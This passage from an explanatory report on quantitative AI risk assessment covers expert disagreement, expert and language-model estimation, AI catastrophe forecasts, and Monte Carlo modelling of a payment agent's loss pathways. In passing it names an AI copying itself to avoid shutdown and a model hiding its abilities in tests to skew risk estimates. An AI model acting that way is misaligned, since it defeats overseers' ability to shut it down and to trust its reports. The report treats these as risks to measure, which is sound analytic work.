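Where past forecasts have known outcomes, the assessor can use them to learn which method and weights work best. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this for 70 AI forecasters, using more than 1,000 questions in each of 16 comparison groups. With the learned weights applied directly to the probabilities, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest single forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups. Each group had about 70 such pairs, so some of these successes may be luck. Nobody can learn weights this way for $100 million losses caused by payment agents. The assessor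 should therefore calculate both averages and, if they lead to different decisions, report the individual estimates and find out why those estimates differ.

### Why the two groups stayed apart

Lohn's two figures come from a Forecasting Research Institute project designed to explain the gap between them. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned specialists. The researchers chose participants for their disagreement, so the average of the two groups doesn't represent expert opinion in general. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

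The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of even this small change came from persuasion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4.

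Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain it either. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

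The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90 per cent for the sceptics, 88 for the concerned). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or another severe harm, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Much of the 250-fold gap between the groups was therefore a disagreement about timing.

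The disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of forecasting. Two experts can therefore agree on how to split a pathway and still disagree about whether to trust the product of its step probabilities at all. More discussion would probably not have helped, and an assessor who insists on consensus in such a case will get either a stalemate or an answer that nobody believes.

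### Keeping the highest estimate

PRA for AI handles disagreement differently, by having assessors keep the highest estimate that has sound reasoning behind it. This makes sense because if four people see no danger and the fifth has noticed that clients can switch off the approval limit, the fifth person's estimate should not be averaged away as an outlier. The rule depends on assessors writing down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, as Wisakanto and colleagues require. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a high estimate reflects good reasoning or only an assessor's tendency to worry.

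But the highest of several estimates is usually too high, even if every expert is unbiased. Suppose five experts each make a random error of typically a factor of 3 in either direction. The highest of five random errors lies, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the middle, so the chosen estimate is typically too high by a factor of

$$3^{1.16} \approx 3.6$$

With ten experts the factor is 5.4, so a company could make its system look safer by consulting fewer people. If the assessor applies the rule separately to each of four unlikely steps, the product is typically about 170 times too high. Requiring experts to give good reasons removes some careless answers, but an expert can have a good reason for thinking a danger exists and still overestimate it.

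Using the highest estimate seems sensible for a first screening, where missing a danger is worse than studying something harmless. But it is a poor basis for deciding whether a safeguard is worth $2 million. The assessor could keep the highest estimate as a reason to investigate and use a combined estimate to calculate whether the safeguard is worth the money.

### Language models as experts

Human panels take a lot of experts' time. One of SaferAI's risk models can take a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant kind of crime, and there are few of them. If a model has 20 quantities, each estimated at five levels of AI capability, the four questions and the two rounds bring the total to 800 answers per expert. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, by which time a developer may have released a new AI system.

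SaferAI has therefore tried language models as estimators, after first running a pilot with people. In the pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely criminals would be to develop working malware with the help of AI systems that could solve progressively harder benchmark tasks. In the simulated version, a language model first analyses what solving a given task implies about an AI system's abilities. It then sets a plausible range, checks itself for over- and under-confidence, and gives an estimate with reasons. It does this five times, each time told to answer as a different specialist, such as a "red team operator", who breaks into companies' systems at their request. The final estimate is the unweighted average of the five answers.

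Murray and colleagues report four tests of this method. The estimator could tell from descriptions alone which hacking tasks took human teams longest. Its estimates of uplift rose with the difficulty of the tasks that the criminals' AI could solve, and they moved in the right direction when the attacker became more skilled or the defender better prepared. It also agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts on the trend and the reasons for it. These tests would catch an estimator that produced nonsense, but one whose answers were all three times too high could pass the first three. The fourth doesn't show that the estimates are accurate either, because nobody knows which human group was right.

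SaferAI also checked the language model by giving it the same AI models' scores on two benchmarks that test similar skills. Its estimates of uplift were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This suggests that the estimates are consistent, but they could still all be too high or too low. On one complete risk model, replacing the human experts with the language model changed the expected harm. The language model rated AI systems that had mastered a set of hacking-competition puzzles lower than the experts did, because such puzzles differ from real attacks, which is a reasonable argument.

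Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy more directly. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and had panels of five simulated experts estimate it from the other agents' results. The two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other agents. However, the panels' stated ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Most of the accuracy came from knowing the agents' names, and the descriptions of the benchmarks added little. So the panels knew which AI systems were good, which is useful, but estimating how often a criminal gang would succeed with one requires much more. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated studies of real risks, the panels agreed with human experts on most quantities and differed most on distant forecasts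 and open-ended counts.

Using AI to estimate the dangers of AI is also somewhat circular. If developers and the public underrate some ability of current models, the estimator's training text probably underrates it too. A model that hides its abilities in tests might also give low estimates of what such models can do, although none of these studies looked for that. Using five profiles of one model doesn't solve this, because they share its knowledge. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five answers reduces the typical error by only 8 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for five independent experts. Using models from different developers should help somewhat, but Peng and colleagues cite research showing that the forecasts of leading models can be highly correlated. Human experts are not fully independent either, especially if they consult a chatbot before answering.

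The assessor can sensibly have language models estimate the many quantities that hardly affect the result, and reserve the human experts' month for the few that affect it substantially. The assessor can also give the models and the experts the same test questions.

### Forecasts of the whole scenario

Some recent projects ask for an estimate of the whole scenario rather than of each step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophes, defined as events that kill at least a tenth of the world's population. It appears to be the project that Harford described. The models at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research,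 and the forecasts are updated weekly. The dashboard shows the median forecast. The institute also put similar questions to a panel of human experts in May and June.

| Catastrophe | AIRO, 10 September 2026 | Human experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

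The models gave only a 0.01 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months, so their forecast for 2030 implies that the yearly risk will rise more than tenfold soon afterwards. Their forecasts also differed from each other; for 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5 per cent. Assuming faster AI progress over the next six months than the models had forecast raised their 2030 forecasts by a factor of 1.42.

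The institute trusts these forecasts mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting real events. But a good record on questions with known outcomes may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. AIRO's clearest advantage is that the same questions are repeated every week, so an assessor who sees a sudden change in the forecasts can look for its cause.

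A much larger human study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), produced more alarming estimates. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest average shown for the five most severe risks was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Assuming practical countermeasures, the experts still put five risks above 10 per cent and all 24 above 5 per cent.

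"Catastrophic" covers far more here than in AIRO. An event would count if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. At the $10 million per death behind most of the thresholds in PRA for AI, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who gave 20 per cent may therefore have been thinking of an expensive cyberattack or of a pandemic.

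The numbers also can't be combined as if the 24 risks were independent, because the risks overlap a great deal. If they were independent, with 18 at 10 per cent and the other six at 5, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 89 per cent. But an AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability, and the experts may have included its full probability both times. Judging 24 risks separately may also inflate the estimates, as Tversky and Koehler found when people judged causes of death one by one.

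Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The 95 per cent interval around the 21.5 per cent estimate, from 16.9 to 26.4, shows how precisely they measured the panel's average opinion. Surveying many more people would narrow the interval, even if all of them were wrong.

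## Combining the steps into one estimate

The payment agent's pathway through large transfers has four steps. Suppose that records, tests and experts have given the assessor these estimates:

| Step, given that the earlier ones have happened | Median | Error factor | 90 per cent range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent obtains permission to make large transfers alone | 50% | 1.5 | 33% to 75% |
| It issues wrong or manipulated transfers | 20% | 3 | 7% to 60% |
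| Automatic checks miss them | 30% | 2 | 15% to 60% |
| Losses pass $100 million before people intervene | 10% | 5 | 2% to 50% |

The error factor is the 95th percentile divided by the median, and it measures how far off the assessor thinks the estimate could be. Each estimate has a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The true value is therefore as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. A lognormal curve has no upper limit, so the assessor treats any value above 100 per cent as 100 per cent.

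Multiplying the four medians gives 0.3 per cent. The range around that figure depends on whether the errors in the four estimates are related. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error factor is

$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 1.5)^2 + (\ln 3)^2 + (\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 5)^2} \approx 8.2$$

Dividing and multiplying 0.3 per cent by 8.2 gives a 90 per cent range of about 0.04 to 2.5 per cent.

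But perhaps all four estimates depend on the same unknown, such as how closely clients supervise the agent. If clients are more careless than the assessor thinks, all four are too low. Nothing cancels in that case, and the error factors simply multiply:

$$1.5 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 45$$

The range becomes about 0.007 to 13.5 per cent. Its upper end is more than five times as high as before, although none of the four estimates has changed.

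### Monte Carlo simulation

These shortcuts work only because every distribution is lognormal, and they ignore the cap at 100 per cent. Monte Carlo simulation works for almost any model. For the payment agent, a computer would do the following:

1. Draw a random value for each step from its distribution, for example 46, 31, 24 and 5 per cent.
2. Replace any value above 100 per cent with 100.
3. Multiply the four values. Here the result is 0.17 per cent.
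4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results from lowest to highest.

When the 10,000 results are sorted from lowest to highest, the 500th and 9,500th mark the ends of the 90 per cent range, and the middle one is the median. The mean is the average of all 10,000. To simulate a single unknown that affects all four steps, the computer draws one random percentile and uses it for every step. If it draws the 95th, the values are 75, 60, 60 and 50 per cent, and their product is 13.5 per cent.

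| Result for the pathway | Independent errors | One unknown drives all four |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent range | 0.04% to 2.5% | 0.007% to 13.5% |
| Mean | 0.7% | 3% |
| Share of draws above 2 per cent | 7% | 21% |

The simulation calculates what the assessor's estimates imply. It adds no information about the agent, so the result is only as good as those estimates and the assumption about how they are related.

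### Why the mean is higher than the median

The median is the same in both columns, but the mean is more than four times as high when the errors are shared. This is because multiplying an estimate by a factor raises it by more than dividing it by the same factor lowers it. Suppose an estimate of 0.3 per cent is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The true chance is then either 0.03 or 3 per cent, and the average of those is about 1.5 per cent.

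The company needs the mean chance of a loss to make decisions about costs, because when the true chance is unknown, the expected loss is that mean multiplied by the amount at stake. With $100 million at stake, the expected loss is about $0.7 million a year if the errors are independent and $3 million if they are shared. The 24-hour hold on payments to new suppliers costs $2 million a year. Assuming it would block this whole pathway, the hold is worth buying if the errors are shared but not if they are independent. A company that looked only at the medians would reject it in both cases.

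In the shared case, the chance is below the hold's break-even point of 2 per cent in almost four-fifths of the draws. The hold is therefore probably not worth its price, but buying it still makes sense for the same reason that people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

The mean's drawback is that it depends heavily on the extremes. When the errors are shared, the highest 5 per cent of the draws account for nearly two-thirds of it. Without the cap at 100 per cent, the mean would be 4.4 per cent instead of 3. Nobody has good evidence about the top end of the curve, so the assessor should check whether a different shape would change the decision. The estimate also needs enough draws, because the simulated mean is typically within about 0.1 percentage points of the exact answer with 10,000 draws but off by a whole point with 100.

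The median still describes a typical draw, and it hardly moves when the extremes change. But the company can't work out from it how much to spend.

### Related events and related errors

Events can depend on each other, and the assessor's errors in judging them can too. Accounting for one kind of dependence does not account for the other.

Suppose a nuclear plant has two valves of the same make. A cold night might freeze both, so if one fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Analysts account for this dependence between events by using a conditional probability, which here is the probability that the second valve fails given that the first has failed.

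Now suppose the valves fail for unrelated reasons, but nobody knows how reliable their make is. Squaring the average failure rate then gives too low a chance that both fail, as it did for the museum's alarm in two burglaries, because both valves have the same unknown true rate. If the analyst is wrong about one valve's rate, the analyst is also wrong about the other's, even though the valves do not affect each other. Nuclear analysts call this *state-of-knowledge correlation*.

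For the payment agent, wording each step as "given that the earlier ones have happened" accounts for dependence between events if the experts take the condition seriously, but it doesn't correct an error that affects all four answers.

The clearest way to represent a common cause is to add it to the model as a shared parent node, like the power supply in the warehouse example. Suppose one client in four is careless. At careless clients, the agent issues bad transfers with a probability of 50 per cent and the checks miss them with a probability of 60. At careful clients, the figures are 10 and 20 per cent. Averaged over all clients, the probabilities are 20 and 30 per cent, which multiply to 6 per cent. But the chance that both happen is

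$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.09$$

or 9 per cent, because the two failures tend to happen at the same clients. An expert who had properly assumed that the agent was already issuing bad transfers would have put the chance that the checks miss them at 45 per cent, not 30. The 30 per cent in the payment agent's table has to be an answer to that conditional question, or the product is too low.

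In this example, carelessness varies from client to client. If the assessor instead doesn't know how careless clients are in general, the same parent node can represent the shared error. The computer draws one level of carelessness, uses it for every step, and then draws again.

Another important parent node is the possibility that testers have failed to bring out an AI model's full abilities. Murray and colleagues expect that this doubt would outweigh every other input in a risk model that represented it explicitly.

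Without a parent node, the assessor has to judge how closely each pair of inputs is related. Each of $n$ inputs pairs with the $n-1$ others, but that counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The payment agent's four inputs form 6 pairs, but ten inputs would form 45. A parent node needs only one link to each input, so it takes far less work if the assessor can identify the shared cause. Most current models avoid this work by assuming that the inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

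An assessor who can't find the cause can try several degrees of correlation. If every pair of the payment agent's errors has a correlation of 0.5, the mean is about 1.5 per cent. It reaches 2 per cent at a correlation of roughly 0.7. The company therefore only needs to judge whether the correlation is above or below 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 seems high for four estimates from separate sources, but quite possible if one person supplied all of them.

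### One expert at a time

When several experts have estimated every step, a simulation can either pick an expert at random for each step or use one expert's values for all the steps in a draw. Suppose one expert gives each of four steps a probability of 10 per cent and another gives each 90 per cent. The first expert's product is 0.01 per cent and the second's is 66 per cent, so using one expert per draw gives an average of 33 per cent. If the simulation picks an expert afresh for each step, each step averages 50 per cent and the product averages only about 6 per cent. Most of these draws mix the two experts' answers, producing combinations that neither expert believes.

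SaferAI therefore uses one expert at a time. In each draw, the computer picks an expert at random, with equal chances, and takes every value from the distributions fitted to that expert's answers, so the results keep each expert's general optimism or pessimism. This seems clearly better than mixing experts, but it captures only the errors that differ between experts, not the ones they share. It also treats the errors within one expert's answers as unrelated unless the model includes a common cause for them.

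An online survey of 42 people who follow the debate about AI risk shows how much the choice matters. The questions were based on Carlsmith's premises, but had no 2070 deadline and covered only AI that escapes human control. A simulation then created 5,000 artificial sets of answers by drawing the answer to each question at random from the survey responses. The risk of catastrophe was below 3 per cent in about half of the sets, and the geometric mean of the odds across all sets corresponded to a risk of 1.6 per cent. The person who ran the simulation concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

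The simulation shows that a product of uncertain probabilities is lopsided. One very low answer makes the whole product low, and the other answers cannot raise it because no probability exceeds 100 per cent. A single figure also does not show the wide range of results. The risk was 50 per cent or more in about 5 per cent of the artificial sets.

The 5,000 results that gave the figure of 1.6 per cent have an ordinary mean of about 9.6 per cent, which is the figure to use for a decision if each simulated set of answers is equally likely to be right. Much of the remaining difference from a higher estimate comes from mixing different people's answers, since the mean was about 17.3 per cent when each person's answers stayed together. The simulated sets are combinations of opinions, not possible worlds with known frequencies. If half of them give a risk below 3 per cent, that is evidence of disagreement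 among 42 people, and only indirectly evidence about AI.

### Separating chance from ignorance

The simulations so far give a range for the probability of a loss, which reflects what the assessor doesn't know. They don't show how much losses would vary from year to year. A two-level simulation separates the assessor's uncertainty from this yearly variation. The outer loop draws one possible state of the world, for example that thieves make 400 attempts a year and 2 per cent succeed. The inner loop keeps those figures fixed and simulates perhaps 1,000 years, randomly varying the number of successful attempts and the amount stolen in each. The computer then draws a different state of the world and simulates another 1,000 years.

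Each round of the inner loop gives a probability that losses pass $100 million. The spread of these probabilities shows how uncertain the assessor is about that probability. The company can then distinguish a risk that is well understood but varies a lot from one that is unknown, and more research would help only with the second.

The inner loop is useful when the model contains amounts, such as losses. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it only reproduces the probability drawn in the outer loop. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the average annual loss is between $10 million and $30 million. The loss in a given year may still be unlikely to fall in that range, because a rare billion-dollar loss can produce the same average as many small ones.

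Murray and colleagues mention the two-level version but use a single loop to keep their method simple, so all the spread in their results is uncertainty about averages. They warn that this probably underestimates the total risk when rare, extreme losses make up much of it. Their experts estimate the average damage and a range around it, and few people can intuitively include a once-in-a-century attack in an average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately. They aimed to support claims about the chance of exceeding a given loss, but a range for the average loss is not enough for that. The payment agent's top event is a loss above $100 million, so an assessor who used their method would have to add the inner loop or estimate the chance of that loss directly, as the fourth step does.

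The method makes other simplifications. It uses curves from a single family for every input. It links inputs through common causes but leaves out statistical tools for correlations whose cause is unknown. It also treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although easy crimes should attract more criminals. Suppose thieves make 300 attempts in a year when 3 per cent succeed and 100 in a year when 1 per cent succeed. They succeed nine times in the first year and once in the second, an average of five times a year. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives only four.

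### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is the fullest use of the method so far. Its nine scenarios range from deceptive emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others cover data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. The steps come from the 14 "tactics" in MITRE ATT&CK, such as gaining entry to a network.

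Each model estimates the expected yearly loss at the baseline, where attackers have no significant help from AI, and at two levels of AI ability. The "state of the art" level matches the best scores of October 2025, which were 55 per cent of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5 per cent of those in BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. At the "saturated" level, AI can reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

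SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom estimated the effect of AI for the risk model of ransomware attacks on small companies. Each had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten quantities at five levels of ability. For the other eight risk models, SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates as five different specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

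In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the October 2025 level raised the expected loss above the baseline, with the largest increase in the scenario where amateurs send deceptive emails. Saturated AI raised the estimates further. The increases were not consistently larger for weak or for strong attackers. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly improved their chance of success or increased the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, partly because the language model predicted that more attempts would attract the police. Among the tactics, AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and doing the final damage, though this varied between scenarios.

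In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI *reduced* the expected loss. The language model argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But SaferAI found another cause, which follows from the difference between a best guess and a mean. For amounts such as ransoms, the method fits a curve with a lowest value $a$, a most likely value $m$ and a highest value $b$, whose mean is

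$$\frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

If the most likely ransom is $1 million and the limits are $0.1 million and $10 million, the mean is $2.35 million. Narrowing the limits to $0.5 million and $1.5 million, with the same best guess, lowers the mean to $1 million. The language model often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way, so part of the apparent benefit of AI to defenders comes from how the model expressed its uncertainty.

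The comparison with human experts is another reason for caution. For ransomware against small companies, the language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' answers implied much larger increases in total risk, in places more than ten times the model's. The distribution from the humans' answers was also so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of the draws. If the humans are right, the results for the other eight scenarios may be far too low, but nobody has shown whether the humans or the model are more accurate.

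Some omissions push the results the other way. The models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no effective safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. We can't tell whether these assumptions outweigh the missing extremes. SaferAI calls the results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. It considers the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. The "state of the art" level is more than a year old, so its results no longer describe the best AI available to attackers.

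Adding the nine results would not give the total risk from AI-assisted cybercrime, because the scenarios are narrow examples and some overlap. For example, most of the damage in the stolen-password scenario occurs when a buyer uses the password for a ransomware attack. SaferAI estimated that stage only roughly, and suggests linking the password model to a ransomware model in future.

### Adding the pathways together

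The payment agent's top event has several pathways too. Suppose their mean probabilities are 0.7 per cent for large transfers, 0.4 per cent for thousands of small losses, and 0.3 per cent for payments that the agent fails to make. If the pathways are independent, the OR rule gives the chance that at least one of them causes the top event:

$$1 - (1 - 0.007)(1 - 0.004)(1 - 0.003) \approx 0.0139$$

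Adding the chances gives 1.4 per cent, which is almost the same because two rare events seldom happen in the same year. The difference matters for likely events, because two independent pathways with a 60 per cent chance each can't have a total chance of 120 per cent.

The assessor should add means, not medians. The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, even if the errors are related, but medians and percentiles generally don't add this way. For ten pathways like the one through large transfers, the medians add up to 3 per cent and the means to nearly 7 per cent.

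Pathways that share a step need more care. Suppose two pathways both require the agent to have permission for large transfers, which has a 50 per cent chance. After that, each has a separate 40 per cent chance of causing the loss. Each pathway has a probability of 20 per cent, and the OR rule would give 36 per cent for the two together. But without the permission, neither can happen. The assessor should count the shared step once, as Murray and colleagues recommend:

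$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.6) = 0.32$$

The top event can also happen when no single pathway is enough to cause it. If thieves take $60 million through forged emails and misread invoices cost another $50 million in the same year, total losses pass the $100 million threshold although neither pathway reached it alone. The OR rule doesn't count such years. A simulation that adds up the losses from every pathway before comparing the total with the threshold would include them.

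The assessor can check the total against estimates of the whole scenario. For the payment agent, the two reference classes gave 0.75 and 2.4 per cent a year, and the total of 1.4 per cent lies between them. But if one unknown drives all four steps, the pathway through large transfers has a probability of 3 per cent on its own. A pathway to the top event can't be more likely than the top event, so in that case either the reference classes are misleading or some of the step estimates are too high. The assessor should find out which before giving the company a number.

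PRA for AI reports the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding their probabilities. Overlapping scenarios therefore aren't counted twice, and an assessor can't raise the result by splitting one danger into five. The method also shows which scenario needs attention. But the result doesn't reflect the number of dangers. One pathway with a 0.2 per cent chance of killing 50 people gets the same level as 50 independent pathways like it, although the chance that at least one of those 50 pathways occurs is 9.5 per cent. Removing 49 of them would not improve the result.

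The method also counts the scenarios in each combination of likelihood and severity, so a reader can estimate a rough total. If 50 independent scenarios of similar severity are in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the chance that at least one happens is between about 5 and 39 per cent. That range is wide, but even its lower end is well above 1 per cent, the top of the band that the maximum would give.

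## Allowing for missing pathways and a wrong model

The simulation of the payment agent's pathway through large transfers gave a mean of 0.7 per cent and a 90 per cent range of 0.04 to 2.5 per cent. Every draw multiplied the same four steps, so if money can leave by a route that bypasses the automatic checks, no draw includes it. The range reflects uncertainty about the inputs but does not account for errors in the diagram.

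Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their experts' ranges describe uncertainty only "within the bounds of the model". They also believe that simulating with these ranges lets them make high-confidence claims about the total risk. That seems right only if the model is sound, and they can't test that by simulating it.

### When the argument may be unsound

An analyst who calculates a probability of one in a billion has really estimated the probability on the assumption that the analysis contains no serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the other possibility:

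$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound})$$

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The reader's total is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would be a far better explanation than very bad luck.

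Suppose the payment agent's assessor is 90 per cent confident in the four-step analysis, and would put the chance of the loss at 5 per cent if the analysis turned out to be unsound:

$$0.9 \times 0.007 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.0113$$

The estimate rises from 0.7 to 1.1 per cent. The same allowance would change a smaller estimate far more, so very small results deserve the most suspicion. If the four steps had given one in a million, the total would be about 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 times as high. If they had given 30 per cent, the total would fall slightly, to 27.5 per cent.

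Ord and colleagues accept that mistakes can generally make an estimate too high as easily as too low, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by much more. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking at a conference on global catastrophic risks mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$, which are smaller than the chance of having copied a formula incorrectly.

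### How often arguments fail

Error rates in other kinds of work give some evidence about $P(\text{unsound})$. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, although lives depend on it. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use have found errors in around 88 per cent of them. Most of those errors probably don't matter much. Even so, a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw doesn't seem pessimistic for a new kind of AI risk model.

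Arithmetic is only one place to look. Ord and colleagues divide soundness into an adequate theory, an adequate model based on it, and correct calculations:

$$P(\text{sound}) = P(\text{theory}) \times P(\text{model} \mid \text{theory}) \times P(\text{calculation})$$

The 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo shows how a model can fail when the theory is right. The designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. For the payment agent, a model failure might be a missing step or a wrong assumption about who can stop a payment. An assessor who is 97 per cent sure of the theory, 94 per cent sure of the model and 99 per cent sure of the arithmetic is about 90 per cent sure that all three are right.

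An argument with more steps is more likely to contain an error. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the chance of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis had mistakenly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected bound was lower, at less than one in a trillion, so the original conclusion was true although the argument for it was unsound.

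### How likely the harm is if the argument fails

$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{unsound})$ is harder to set, and Ord and colleagues think that for physics disasters we have very little idea what it should be. For the payment agent, the total depends heavily on it:

| Chance of the loss if the analysis is unsound | Total, at 90 per cent confidence |
|---:|---:|
| 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 1.1% |
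| 13.9% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 5.6% |

The best guide is evidence that doesn't rely on the suspect analysis. The 20 deployment-years of similar agents gave an estimate of 2.4 per cent for the whole top event, with an upper bound of 13.9 per cent, which makes 50 per cent almost impossible to believe. A figure somewhat above 2.4 per cent seems reasonable, because discovering that the specialists had misunderstood the agent would itself suggest a higher risk. Roughly 5 per cent would fit, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure, so the assessor should also show the totals for other values.

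It also matters whether there is a plausible mechanism for harm. Ord and colleagues make this point in reply to readers who worried that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without any mechanism, they argue, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. An agent that can send money has an obvious mechanism for causing harm.

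The 24-hour hold on payments to new suppliers pays for itself if the total chance of loss is at least 2 per cent. For the total to be that high, the chance of the loss given an unsound analysis would have to be nearly 14 per cent. But if the assessor has misunderstood how money leaves the account, the hold might not work, because the money may be going to existing suppliers. Doubt about the model is therefore a better reason to buy safeguards that work on any route, such as a bank's daily limit on the total leaving the account, than safeguards designed for one pathway.

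### Making room for what is missing

An assessor can add a branch for "other pathways". The payment agent's three pathways have a total probability of 1.4 per cent. Suppose a fraud investigator has files on 20 large losses from payment software, and five of them don't fit any of the three. If the missing pathways account for a quarter of the total risk, the total is 1.4 divided by 0.75, or about 1.9 per cent. This estimate is rough, because a quarter of the cases needn't mean a quarter of the risk, and the old files can't include pathways that only an AI agent creates. It is still better than guessing a small number, since people who see a diagram tend to underestimate the probability of whatever it leaves out.

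In a Bayesian network, a *leak term* allows for missing causes of a node. It is the probability that the event happens when none of the listed causes is present. If the causes are independent, the leak enters the OR rule as one more cause.

Suppose forged bank details, misread invoices and a faulty update have chances of 10, 8 and 3 per cent, respectively, of making the agent issue a run of bad transfers. Together they give a total chance of about 20 per cent. Adding a leak of 5 per cent, to cover causes not on the list, raises the total to about 24 per cent. Leaving the leak out is simpler, but it in effect sets the leak to zero and so assumes that the list of causes is complete.

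The leak covers only unknown reasons for bad transfers, which must still get past the checks and the people watching to cause a loss. A loss that involves no bad transfers, such as a month of unpaid bills, needs its own pathway or a place in the "other" branch. If the 10 per cent chance of an unsound analysis already includes the chance of missing pathways, the assessor should not add an extra branch for them, because that would count the same doubt twice.

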